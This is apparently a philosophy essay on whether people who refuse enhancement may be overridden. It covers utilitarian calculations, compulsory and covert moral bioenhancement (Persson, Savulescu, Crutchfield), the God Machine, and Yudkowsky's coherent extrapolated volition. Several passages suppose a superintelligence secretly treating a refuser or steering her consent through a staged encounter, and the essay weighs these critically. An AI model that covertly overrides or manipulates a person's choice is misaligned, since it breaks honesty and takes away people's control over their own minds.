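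A utilitarian could resist the case for secrecy by adopting a different account of wellbeing. Pearce treats wellbeing as a matter of experience, so an override that Ruth never notices does not reduce hers. Other utilitarians think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Ruth wants to remain unenhanced, and covert treatment frustrates that desire whether or not she ever finds out. If the frustration counts for more than 20 units, overriding her produces less total welfare than respecting her choice, even in perfect secrecy. But this account protects her choice only while her desire outweighs everything else in the total, including the desires that the treatment would let her satisfy later.

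### Who knows Ruth's interests best

Mill's older utilitarian defence of liberty is that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), the transhumanist writer James Hughes extends this argument to society as a whole, which he says should become richer and more intelligent if people choose their own ends than if someone forces improvement on them.

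How much this protects a refuser depends on the chance that overriding her is right and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a correct override gains 20 units and a mistaken one loses 40, perhaps because the treatment destroys something she valued and can't recover. If the decider is right with probability *p*, the expected gain in units is

20*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 40,

which is positive only when *p* is more than two thirds. An official who is right 60 per cent of the time does better than a coin toss and still loses an average of 4 units each time he overrides someone. A superintelligence that is right 99 per cent of the time gains an average of 19.4.

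Knowing that a treatment helps most people is not enough to make the decider right about more than two thirds of refusers. Suppose it would benefit 950 people in every 1,000 and harm the other 50. Some of them sense how it would affect them, so only 10 per cent of those it would benefit refuse, compared with 70 per cent of those it would harm. The treatment would then benefit 95 of the refusers and harm 35. A decider who relied on the 95 per cent success rate would be right about only 73 per cent of refusers, barely above the threshold. Refusal is therefore evidence that the treatment would harm the person, and a good utilitarian would give it weight even if he placed no value on autonomy.

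A mistake could also do more harm than the example assumes. Bostrom warned, in comments to Power, that all emotions, including sadness and jealousy, have natural functions, and that people who trim them carelessly may end up with a fool's paradise. Secrecy makes this worse, because someone who doesn't know she has been altered can't report that something is wrong. If an unnoticed mistake did 80 units of harm instead of 40, the decider would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

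With the original figures of 20, 40 and 0.05 units, the totals for 1,000 refusers in a population of a million are as follows.

| Who decides | Openly | In secret, undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| An official who is right 60% of the time | −54,000 | −4,000 |
| A superintelligence that is right 99% of the time | −30,600 | +19,400 |

A utilitarian would therefore tell the official to leave refusers alone whether or not people would find out, but would tell the superintelligence to do so only if people would find out. Both utilitarian defences of choice rely on the fact that human governments make many mistakes and keep secrets badly, so both weaken as the decider becomes more reliable and more discreet. A utilitarian can still doubt that any real system has a 99 per cent success rate, or that anyone could check it without asking the people affected. These doubts are a sound reason for caution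 about actual machines, but they don't help with Ruth's case, because the treatment would, by stipulation, be good for her.

### Autonomy for the critics, welfare for the converts

Critics of transhumanism say that the movement uses whichever ethic suits the occasion. The philosopher Susan Levin makes this charge at length in *Playing to lose*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. When opponents compare enhancement with the eugenics of the early twentieth century, transhumanists reply that the state ran eugenics, whereas enhancement would be a personal choice. But when they explain why people should want enhancement, they appeal to overall welfare and give autonomy no value of its own. If enhancement is a personal choice, refusing it must be legitimate, yet the welfare arguments imply that refusal is irrational.

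Levin argues that advocates of cognitive enhancement rely on the welfare argument even when they don't acknowledge it. They compare enhancement to vaccines, fluoridated water and seatbelts, which governments require because they benefit the population. The bioethicist John Harris counts a condition as harmful "relative to possible alternatives", so failing to use an available enhancement becomes a harm. This would remove much of the protection that Mill's harm principle gives Ruth. Levin also says that Bostrom favours pressuring people through health insurance and education to prepare society for legal mandates. If she reads him correctly, that position is hard to reconcile with his statement in the FAQ that others should respect a choice to remain unenhanced.

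Transhumanists who deny any connection with eugenics usually have the Nazis in mind. Her comparison is most damaging where she looks instead at British and American eugenicists such as Julian Huxley and Hermann Muller, who openly put overall wellbeing first. In the United States, this priority went together with laws on sterilisation, immigration and marriage.

Hughes describes a similar split from inside the movement and traces it to the Enlightenment. Some Enlightenment thinkers trusted free individuals, while others hoped that enlightened monarchs would reorganise society rationally on behalf of subjects who didn't know their own interests. He thinks transhumanists have inherited both attitudes. They are overwhelmingly civil libertarians, but many doubt that ordinary people can judge what is good for them, and some would hand power to a benevolent AI.

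Hughes reports that in surveys of World Transhumanist Association members in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not affirm that multi-party democracy with civil liberties is the best existing political system. This doesn't show that a third favoured rule by experts, because libertarians such as Max More also doubted democracy's value. They wanted less government of every kind, and would be among the least likely to force treatment on Ruth.

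Part of the charge is easy to answer. A friend can tell Ruth that the treatment would make her happier, and even that she is foolish to refuse it, without believing that anyone may force it on her. The bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane reply similarly about choosing which children to have. They think parents have a moral duty in making that choice, but that the law should not enforce it.

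Levin rejects the reply because she thinks a utilitarian basis for the duty undermines any barrier between moral and legal obligation. This is too quick, because enforcing a duty is a separate act with its own harms, including the fear and error in the calculations above. A utilitarian can therefore consistently think that Ruth ought to accept the treatment and that forcing her would be wrong. But Levin is right that the strength of the barrier depends on how large those harms are. A transhumanist whose only principle is welfare can promise Ruth that nobody will treat her against her will only while overriding people remains error-prone and hard to hide. Believing in side constraints as well would let them make that promise regardless of the effect on total welfare.

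Hughes wants to keep liberal democracy and make people better at using it. He argues that cognitive enhancement, assistive AI and electronic communication would help ordinary citizens know and pursue their own interests. Ruth would decline the enhancement, but she could accept advice from the AI. If she still refused after good advice, her refusal would be stronger evidence that the treatment was wrong for her. Hughes admits that he too would be tempted by an enlightened despot if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward.

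## The case for compulsory enhancement to protect other people

Mill's harm principle would still allow force against Ruth to protect other people. Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson think such protection may require moral bioenhancement, because modern technology has made ordinary human failings dangerous to everyone.

### The argument step by step

Persson and Savulescu first published their argument in 2008, restated and defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), and expanded it into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument has roughly six steps.

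1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Technology puts the means of mass killing into more and more hands. By the middle of the twentieth century a few states could destroy the world with nuclear weapons. This century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so with biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause such harm, a huge population will contain some of them.
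4. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, and moral education alone probably can't adapt it to present dangers.
5. We should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice.
6. The people who most need such treatment are the least likely to volunteer for it. If it proves safe and effective, there are strong reasons to make it compulsory.

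To support the first step, Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, while few ever get the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing one is enough to end it. They call the worst case "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. Harris objected that a good person could save the world just as quickly by killing whoever was about to destroy it. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would save the world only until the next attempt, and that a single successful attempt could never be undone.

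The third step makes the argument urgent, but it sets a very high standard for the treatment. If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. A treatment that removed the wish in 99 per cent of them would leave 80. If any one of the 80 could end civilisation alone, the world would still be in great danger. Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement is necessary but do not claim that it is sufficient, and they agree with Harris that incompetence is dangerous too.

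Their more recent argument relies less on people being malicious. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) respond to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is fairly optimistic about the far future because people rarely do harm for its own sake. They agree that such harm is rare, but argue that people favour themselves, their families and the near future, and so cause harms such as climate change as a side effect or by mistake. They still conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, including by biomedical means.

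A lone attacker is dangerous even if everyone else has had the treatment, so a programme to prevent such attacks has to reach nearly everybody. Climate change, however, depends on what most people do. If 80 per cent of voters accepted treatment and became more willing to make sacrifices for future generations, they could pass the necessary laws and leave the other 20 per cent unenhanced. The case for compulsion therefore rests mainly on the danger from lone attackers.

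Who would run the programme is also a problem. In the guest post *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed*, Andersson (2014) argues that the moral failings that make enhancement desirable also stand in its way, since the people in charge would share them. A benevolent superintelligence would avoid this problem, and Savulescu and Persson had already imagined something like one.

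### The God Machine

The God Machine comes from *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012). *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors every human being's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gravely wrong acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided on one, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because its inventors regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself and accept it only to prevent something worse.

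Persson and Savulescu think that people who never form such an intention lose almost nothing. Suppose a woman stays in a room because she wants to, unaware that someone has locked the door. They argue that she stays freely, since the lock had no effect on her decision. They follow Harry Frankfurt, who argued that responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision, even if the person could not have decided otherwise. On this view, a man who rejects murder for his own reasons would deserve the same credit with the machine as without it.

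Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine takes away a would-be murderer's freedom and ability to murder, which is more than a law does. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their 2012 justification that the law already forbids serious crimes and that any loss of freedom matters less than the absence of victims.

The comparison with the locked room works best when people don't know about the machine. If they do know, they may have trouble judging themselves and one another. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* raises the problem that nobody could justifiably praise a person for not committing a grave wrong. A man who has never wanted to hurt anyone, as far as he remembers, couldn't tell whether he was decent or whether the machine had made him forget wanting to.

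Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the God Machine could leave people unfree even if it never acted on them. He draws on a view of freedom in which a slave whose kind master always lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. People would depend on the machine in the same way. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts the machine prevents. But some acts, such as torturing the innocent, would be permanently prevented and others permanently permitted, and the machine would change the mind of any member about to vote otherwise. This arrangement could protect Ruth better than any ordinary law if refusing enhancement were permanently permitted, but if the original list were wrong, nobody could correct it.

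Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build a God Machine, but use the idea to test whether freedom must always come first. In the interview *To Be Human is to Be Better*, Savulescu and Giannopoulou (2025) discuss a simpler device, an ankle bracelet that would immobilise an adult who was about to abuse a child. Savulescu thinks we should at least explore the bracelet, and consider using a God Machine for the same purpose if we had one. He also warns that a real machine would make mistakes and that people could misuse it.

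### Harris on the freedom to do wrong

John Harris, who favours many other enhancements, has been the most persistent critic of the project. He describes the gap between knowing what is good and doing it as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". He wants people to have moral, legal and prudential reasons not to do wrong, but to remain able to do it. In *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016), he adds that being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong, so someone who does no evil because a machine or a drug prevents it has not become good.

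Persson and Savulescu reply that moral bioenhancement would not eliminate freedom on either of two accounts of what freedom is. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, moral bioenhancement would simply cause them to do what they think right more often, as a virtuous person's character already does. If freedom requires some choices to be undetermined, no treatment could fully control a free person, so some freedom would survive. They also argue that women have on average a greater capacity for sympathy than men, and nobody thinks women are less free.

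This is a good answer to the claim that strong moral motives make people unfree, but it doesn't address who put the motives there. A woman who becomes kinder by thinking about her life and a woman whose government secretly makes her kinder may have identical motives afterwards, but only the first has governed her own life. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, considers an objection of this sort, based on relations between people rather than on what each can do. He thinks Harris's own version doesn't explain why the freedom to do wrong should matter more than people behaving well.

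Harris objected that the God Machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. This objection is weak for murder and torture, because people could still learn from smaller mistakes, and a victim should not have to die so that a murderer can learn. Savulescu also notes that prison already takes away people's freedom to kill. Harris's objection is stronger against treating the whole population, because most of the people it would change were never going to commit an atrocity.

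Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, proposes improving morality without moral bioenhancement. He argues that the only reliable methods are socialisation, education, parental supervision and general cognitive enhancement, and thinks this will stay true for the foreseeable future. Persson and Savulescu worry that cognitive enhancement alone would speed up the invention of weapons. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reply that delaying cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu had proposed pursuing both at once and denied wanting a delay.

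### Whether a compulsory programme should be secret

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He doesn't defend compulsion at length, and he assumes that the enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. He imagines doctors giving it to children alongside their vaccinations without telling the parents, though the doctors might not know either. He also considers delivering it through the public water supply and the ventilation of public buildings.

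Crutchfield treats the programme as a public health measure because it would protect a population, so it has to balance several values. Alexander Zambrano denies that it qualifies. He argues that a public health measure may restrict liberty only if both the specific harm and the way it would come about are identifiable, and there is direct evidence that the harm is imminent or would be without the measure. Quarantine can meet these conditions, but a programme to prevent ultimate harm meets none of them, since that harm could be anything from a plague to a war.

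Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, replies that these conditions would also forbid taxing tobacco, fluoridating water and quarantining someone with a new disease before anyone understands how it spreads. He is right that they are too strict as a general rule. But permanently changing someone's character is a much greater intrusion than taxing cigarettes, so it is reasonable to demand better evidence for it.

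Crutchfield then compares an open programme with a secret one on each public health value. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert*, accepts that these values are relevant but disputes the results of the comparison.

**Utility.** People who know about the programme can avoid it, so Crutchfield expects an open one to prevent fewer catastrophes. People treated against their will also suffer from knowing it. Austin-Eames replies that a higher risk does not justify secrecy unless we know how much higher it is. He compares the secret programme to disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines in Britain, where only 3 per cent of people had refused vaccination in the summer of 2021. He adds that many people might be glad to know that they and their neighbours were becoming better people.

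The overall refusal rate can be a poor guide to how many dangerous people would avoid treatment. Suppose a population of a million includes ten people who would cause a catastrophe. If 3 per cent of people avoid treatment at random, on average 0.3 of the ten will avoid it. If the dangerous people are especially keen to avoid it, nine of the ten might do so even though the overall rate is still 3 per cent. Crutchfield's case is much stronger in the second situation. Austin-Eames therefore calls for research on how many people would refuse and how dangerous they would be.

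Crutchfield argues that a secret programme would restrict liberty less than an open one because it wouldn't need penalties for refusal, such as taxes, exclusion or prison. Crutchfield also argues that catastrophes destroy the liberty of the people they kill. Austin-Eames answers that concealing a restriction doesn't remove it. People under the secret programme would only think they had more liberty, just as a woman who chooses to stay in a locked room is still not at liberty to leave.

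**Equality and fairness.** In an open programme, rich people could avoid treatment by paying the penalties, and some doctors might refuse to give it. A secret programme would reach everyone, so nobody could leave the burden to others. Crutchfield admits that the people running it would not be the equals of those receiving it, but says the same is true of any compulsory programme. This reply underrates the effect of secrecy, because the public can't vote officials out over a programme it doesn't know about.

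**Transparency, trust and solidarity.** Crutchfield concedes that an open programme does better than a covert one on transparency and solidarity, and probably on trust. He gives these values less weight because they have been less central to moral and political philosophy. Austin-Eames replies that the amount of each value matters as well as its rank, so a small gain in liberty might not be worth a huge loss of trust. A covert programme would need the cooperation of many people, and he thinks one of them would probably reveal it. That could cause riots and make people suspicious of ordinary vaccines. The utilitarian calculation about Ruth's covert treatment depended on the same risk of discovery.

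**Autonomy.** Crutchfield divides autonomy into authenticity, which means that a person's desires are her own, and independence from outside manipulation. He thinks open and covert programmes affect independence equally, since the treatment is the same. Zambrano objects that people who know about the treatment can resist its effects or embrace them. Crutchfield answers that if they could resist, the treatment wouldn't work. Austin-Eames agrees that people may be unable to reject deep moral motives once they have them, but points out that only an open programme lets them refuse the treatment beforehand. They might go to prison for refusing, but they would have decided for themselves.

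Crutchfield thinks secrecy is better for authenticity, because people embrace new motives more easily if they don't know where those motives came from. Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people cruel. If feeling at home with a desire makes it authentic, their new cruelty is authentic too. Crutchfield accepts this, arguing that all our mental states have outside causes, and compares the genius's influence to a display of watermelons that makes a shopper want one. Austin-Eames observes that brainwashed people would also count as authentic on this view. Another odd implication of Crutchfield's account is that telling someone the truth about her past could take away her autonomy.

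Crutchfield acknowledges that although his argument commits supporters of compulsion to accepting secrecy, someone who finds secrecy intolerable can instead reject compulsion. Rejecting compulsion is more plausible, because the benefit of secrecy depends on unknown risks, while secrecy is certain to take away people's chance to refuse.

### Rakić's voluntary alternative

Vojin Rakić supports moral bioenhancement but wants it to be voluntary. As Crutchfield summarises his case, Rakić thinks that destroying free will would itself be a kind of ultimate harm, so a compulsory programme would bring about part of what it was meant to prevent. He also argues that compulsion would make some treatments useless. The hormone oxytocin, for example, could improve people only if they also reflected on how to act, and compulsion would undermine that reflection. Rakić would justify moral bioenhancement by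 the pursuit of happiness, which gives people a reason to choose it themselves.

Crutchfield replies that the people who volunteer are not the ones we should worry about. Rakić also remarks in passing that voluntary treatment preserves the perception of freedom, and Crutchfield answers that a covert programme would preserve it too. This second reply works only if the perception of freedom is what matters, which a defender of free will can deny.

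The first is a serious problem for Rakić with lone attackers, because a man planning to release a plague won't take a drug to make himself kinder. But voluntary treatment could still help with dangers that depend on average behaviour, and it could make ordinary people more willing to report him. Rakić's claim about free will is harder to accept, because extinction would also end free will, and a treatment that strengthened sympathy would leave people with plenty of choices.

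### Whether such treatments exist

These arguments concern treatments that nobody has yet. Crutchfield places the technology somewhere between non-existent and nascent, and says that no current intervention is safe and effective enough. In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that nobody had found a sufficiently precise biomedical means, partly because the research was so new, and that perhaps nobody ever would. Twelve years later, they still called for "whatever available means that are safe and effective" without naming one.

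Oxytocin was the best-known candidate. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave 58 men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. The men then played a game in which they could send money to a stranger, who would receive a larger sum and could return some of it or keep it all. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six of the 29 on placebo.

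In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck and colleagues (2020) tested a much larger sample of 677 people, using methods they had registered in advance. They found no effect on trust in the condition that matched the original experiment. An exploratory analysis suggested that oxytocin might increase trust in people who are not very trusting when they have had no contact with the other players, but that would need a separate test.

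Even a reliable effect on trust would not have shown that oxytocin makes people more moral, because a more trusting person might give more to strangers but might also be easier for a fanatic to recruit. In his reply to Zambrano, Crutchfield says that oxytocin may improve some people's moral capacities in some conditions, but not safely and effectively enough for widespread use.

Drugs can suppress a particular drive, and Savulescu mentions that many countries offer paedophiles medication to lower their libido. This treats people with a known and specific tendency, and it doesn't strengthen altruism or a sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu infer from the difference in sympathy between men and women that moral motivation has a partly biological basis. But upbringing could explain some of that difference, and there may be no safe way to change a trait even if it has a biological basis. The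 argument for compulsion depends on a treatment that works on nearly everyone, including people determined to do harm, and the oxytocin research is nowhere near providing one.

### What the argument implies for Ruth

The treatment Ruth declined was not meant to make her more moral. By Persson and Savulescu's reasoning, greater intelligence without better motives gives a person more power to do harm. If their argument applies to her original refusal at all, it slightly favours leaving her as she is. The case would be different if her poor judgement made her careless with dangerous equipment.

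Suppose instead that the superintelligence offers Ruth a treatment that would make her more altruistic, and she declines that too. She threatens nobody, but a human government might still want to treat her because it can't tell her apart from someone dangerous. Crutchfield defends treating people who don't need it by pointing out that quarantine often confines healthy people, but it does so because doctors don't know who is infected. A superintelligence that could read people's intentions as the God Machine does would know that Ruth was harmless.

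Crutchfield suspects that few people are harmless, because most of us contribute to dangers such as climate change. Ruth's share of those dangers is tiny, and a superintelligence could reduce it by inventing cheaper clean energy or by asking her to pay for her emissions.

The argument also assumes that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. Crutchfield defends this assumption by listing what a government would otherwise have to do, including stopping nuclear proliferation, controlling dangerous research and keeping dictators out of power. He says these tasks might be no easier than enhancing everyone. They could be much easier for a superintelligence, which could check every order for dangerous genetic material, disable weapons before anyone used them, or stop an attacker at his door. The God Machine is another alternative to moral bioenhancement. It would never alter Ruth, because she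 would never decide to kill anyone. Public health ethics, which Crutchfield relies on, requires the least restrictive effective means, and these measures would restrict Ruth less than a permanent change to her motives.

Monitoring would still have drawbacks for Ruth. The God Machine would read all her thoughts, and even ordinary surveillance on the necessary scale might be oppressive. Persson and Savulescu doubt that people have a right to privacy. Savulescu says he is comfortable with the extensive surveillance in Singapore, where he lives, but would find constant monitoring for minor offences very burdensome. Some people might prefer a treatment to being watched. If either would keep others safe, the superintelligence could let each person choose, and Ruth could accept monitoring and keep the mind she has.

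There could be threats that even a superintelligence couldn't stop in this way, such as a pathogen that anyone could make in an hour from kitchen ingredients. If the superintelligence also couldn't tell who would make one, Persson and Savulescu's argument would apply fully to Ruth. A defender of side constraints could not easily justify forcing enhancement on her as self-defence, because she would be a harmless person whom the superintelligence could not distinguish from a threat. The defender would have to decide whether preventing a catastrophe justifies breaking the constraint, a question Nozick left open.

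None of this gives the superintelligence a reason to treat Ruth for her own benefit. Savulescu opposes that too. Although he would consider using a machine to stop a child's abuser, he told Giannopoulou that "machine paternalism" would be "deeply dehumanizing". He thinks AI should help people deliberate but not replace their judgement.

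## The case for letting a benevolent superintelligence decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written for more than two decades about how to make superintelligence safe. He once told people not to worry, because a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions. In a 2008 essay, he called this self-deception and said he had managed not to believe in superintelligent paternalism because he was afraid of what others would think if he defended it.

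The essay starts from *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which AIs will alter anyone's brain on request and no peaceful activity is illegal. An adult can destroy her own judgement in one rash moment, and nobody may then cure her against her will. Yudkowsky thinks this world would be too dangerous even for a hundred-year-old human, who would have to resist temptation every day.

He argues more broadly that people choose badly and overrate their own choices. He knows someone who is afraid of flying and drives across the country instead, although flying is safer. He also thinks our distrust of officials, which history has justified, may be a poor guide to how much we should trust a benevolent superintelligence.

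Yudkowsky concludes from this only that a benevolent superintelligence may decline to offer certain choices. People could still gain dangerous powers by their own efforts. Someone who wanted to stimulate her brain's pleasure centres might have to learn the neuroscience and build the instruments herself, and by then she might know better. He adds that nobody considers it tyranny that gravity doesn't let them float into space.

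The essay does not defend forced enhancement. If the superintelligence never mentions the treatment, Ruth stays as she is, but forcing it on her would give her powers she has not grown into, which is what Yudkowsky objects to in the novel. His premises could still support forcing it. If people choose badly, Ruth may have been wrong to refuse, and a superintelligence that trusts its own judgement over hers about what to offer could also trust its judgement about her refusal. Anyone who would let the superintelligence withhold the treatment but not force it on her needs a reason to treat the two differently.

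### Steering one's own life

Yudkowsky suggests such a reason in his companion essay *Free to Optimize*, where he argues that people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

Suppose an AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own work. Its goal is for him to have at least $1 million, so it gives him $250 and does nothing more. On one view, he made 99.975 per cent of the money himself. On another, his work made no difference to how much he has, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would be idle.

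If he earns *e* dollars, this policy leaves him with $1,000,000 or *e*, whichever is larger. An AI that gave him a flat million whatever he did would leave him with *e* + $1,000,000. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but under it every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. Yudkowsky seems to favour the second view, on which the AI that gives more interferes less.

Ruth's consent could make as little difference as the man's work. Suppose the superintelligence wants her to accept and predicts that she would refuse a plain offer. It arranges for her to sit beside a charming enhanced stranger on a train, and after a long talk with him she accepts. Nobody has lied to her or forced her. But if the stranger had failed, the superintelligence would have tried her sister next, and then something else, so she was going to accept whatever she thought of the stranger's argument.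 If the superintelligence instead makes one accurate offer and abides by her answer, the outcome depends on her.

Yudkowsky bases this protection on people's preference not to have an outside agent optimise their lives too closely, and holds that a benevolent AI should respect it. This protects Ruth more than the utilitarian argument from fear did, because covert treatment would violate her preference even if she never found out. It protects her less than a side constraint would, because a superintelligence could still weigh her preference against other preferences.

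The essay's remedy is a world with better rules and no meddling gods. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes. They learn how it works and use it. A superintelligence could improve the rules while keeping them just as impersonal, then let people plan around them. Yudkowsky says he hasn't yet thought of a less harmful kind of help, but adds that he is "only human".

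### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for a superintelligence to work out what people want when their stated choices are a poor guide. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

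For harder questions, the superintelligence would model a person's mind in detail and predict what she would want after four changes.

1. She knows more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was.
2. She thinks faster, which also covers thinking better. A man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way if he thought for another week.
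3. She is more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of his volition.
4. She has "grown up farther together" with other people, because nobody's views develop in a padded cell.

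Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he admits are makeshift, of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, which would be high if Ruth accepted the treatment in half of her likely futures and refused it in the rest. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would regret whichever choice she made. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would find it obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

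Yudkowsky thinks that when people act on what they believe a friend would want, they should stay close to what the friend wants now. Humans are unreliable at extrapolating other people's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. If a friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it".

Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to genies. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred orders it to stop arguing and obey. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. This example supports declining dangerous wishes, but it doesn't support enhancing Ruth after she refuses. The genie harms Fred by granting his wish, whereas a genie that accepts Ruth's refusal does nothing to her.

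### A starting procedure

The superintelligence would extrapolate everyone's wishes, not only Ruth's, and act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example. However well informed they were, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from killing them, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine but not choose anyone's toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes conflicted on whether to enhance refusers, it should presumably leave refusers alone too.

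Agreement here depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. This would help refusers if they cared more about staying as they are than others cared about changing them. But giving more weight to intense preferences can also be dangerous. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a bargaining scheme in which each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of hell is then as bad as heaven is good, so this group could demand nearly the whole future for giving up that chance.

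Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more certain before making something happen than before preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying it. Enhancing Ruth is a specific change that she has refused, so an 80 per cent chance that her extrapolated self would want it should not be enough. Waiting also does little harm while the offer remains open. The case for overriding her would be stronger if she were dying and the treatment would save her, because her refusal would then be as permanent as the treatment.

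Yudkowsky withdrew these rules from the core of the proposal within two days, though he left them in the text. He now saw them as possible rules for a later society, because demanding so much agreement at the outset could make a bad procedure too hard to replace. He meant coherent extrapolated volition only as an "initial dynamic", a procedure whose first task is to work out what people would want to replace it with. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or an orderly shutdown. He didn't want programmers to settle moral questions permanently. The Arbital page gives the example of ancient Greeks programming an AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and we may be making mistakes just as large.

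Yudkowsky guessed that people would choose a few universal background rules, simple enough to learn, and would not want an AI to manage individual lives. Such rules might not protect Ruth, because a background rule can itself be an enhancement. For example, he would like to change the present rule that people age and die. If a superintelligence ended ageing for everybody, it would alter Ruth's body even if it never considered her individually.

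Yudkowsky also declined to include a right to refuse. In a series of questions and answers, Christian Rovner, who came to describe himself as a pure libertarian, worried that an extrapolated majority could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that it could. He listed uploading everyone to computers "whether they like it or not" among the things a future humanity might do that would shock us. But he thought a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, while an individual procedure could never become collective. He also expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, though he guessed that the successor procedure would include a bill of rights. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it.

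I think Yudkowsky's worry about one-way steps favours a temporary right to refuse. If a majority enhances the refusers and later decides that they should have had a choice, it may be unable to restore their old minds, whereas if it leaves them alone and changes its mind, most of them will still be there to enhance. Yudkowsky could reply that every extra rule gives the programmers another chance to make a mistake, but this rule would postpone a decision, as his proposal is designed to do.

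### Ruth's false belief

Suppose Ruth instead refuses because she falsely believes that enhanced people stop caring about their old friends. She would accept if she knew the truth. The superintelligence explains the evidence to her, and what it may do next depends on whose will counts.

| Whose will counts | The evidence convinces Ruth | Ruth hears the evidence and doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
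| Her actual will | It treats her with her consent | It leaves her alone |
| Her extrapolated will | It treats her with her consent | It treats her against her refusal |
| Her extrapolated will, which wants her actual will respected | It treats her with her consent | It leaves her alone |

If a short explanation convinces Ruth, extrapolation is hardly needed, because she can decide for herself once she knows the facts. The standards lead to different decisions only when she remains unconvinced, and then nobody can confirm the extrapolation by asking her.

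If her actual will counts, the superintelligence can only keep offering evidence, and she misses something she would have welcomed by her own standards. Letting people be wrong in this way could mean a large loss when the treatment is very valuable.

If Ruth's extrapolated will counts, her case resembles Fred's. He asked for box A only to get the diamond, and she may be refusing the treatment only to keep her friends. Giving it to her would then serve her aim better than obeying her. But she may also want to decide for herself what happens to her brain, and learning the truth about enhanced people's friendships would not remove that wish. The superintelligence has to extrapolate all her aims, including this one.

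The third possibility is that an informed Ruth would take the treatment herself but wouldn't want the superintelligence to give it to the Ruth who is still refusing. Similarly, a woman who wishes she had never started smoking might be glad that her parents didn't lock her in her room to prevent it. Yudkowsky's formula allows for this possibility because it extrapolates people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated".

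In this last case Ruth is as safe as she would be if her actual will counted, but only because she would not want to be overruled even if she were better informed. A neighbour who holds the same false belief just as firmly might want to be overruled if he were better informed. The superintelligence would then treat him and leave her alone, though both had refused in the same words. A defender of rights would object that neither gave permission. Someone who sympathises with Yudkowsky could answer that each gets the kind of help they would want.

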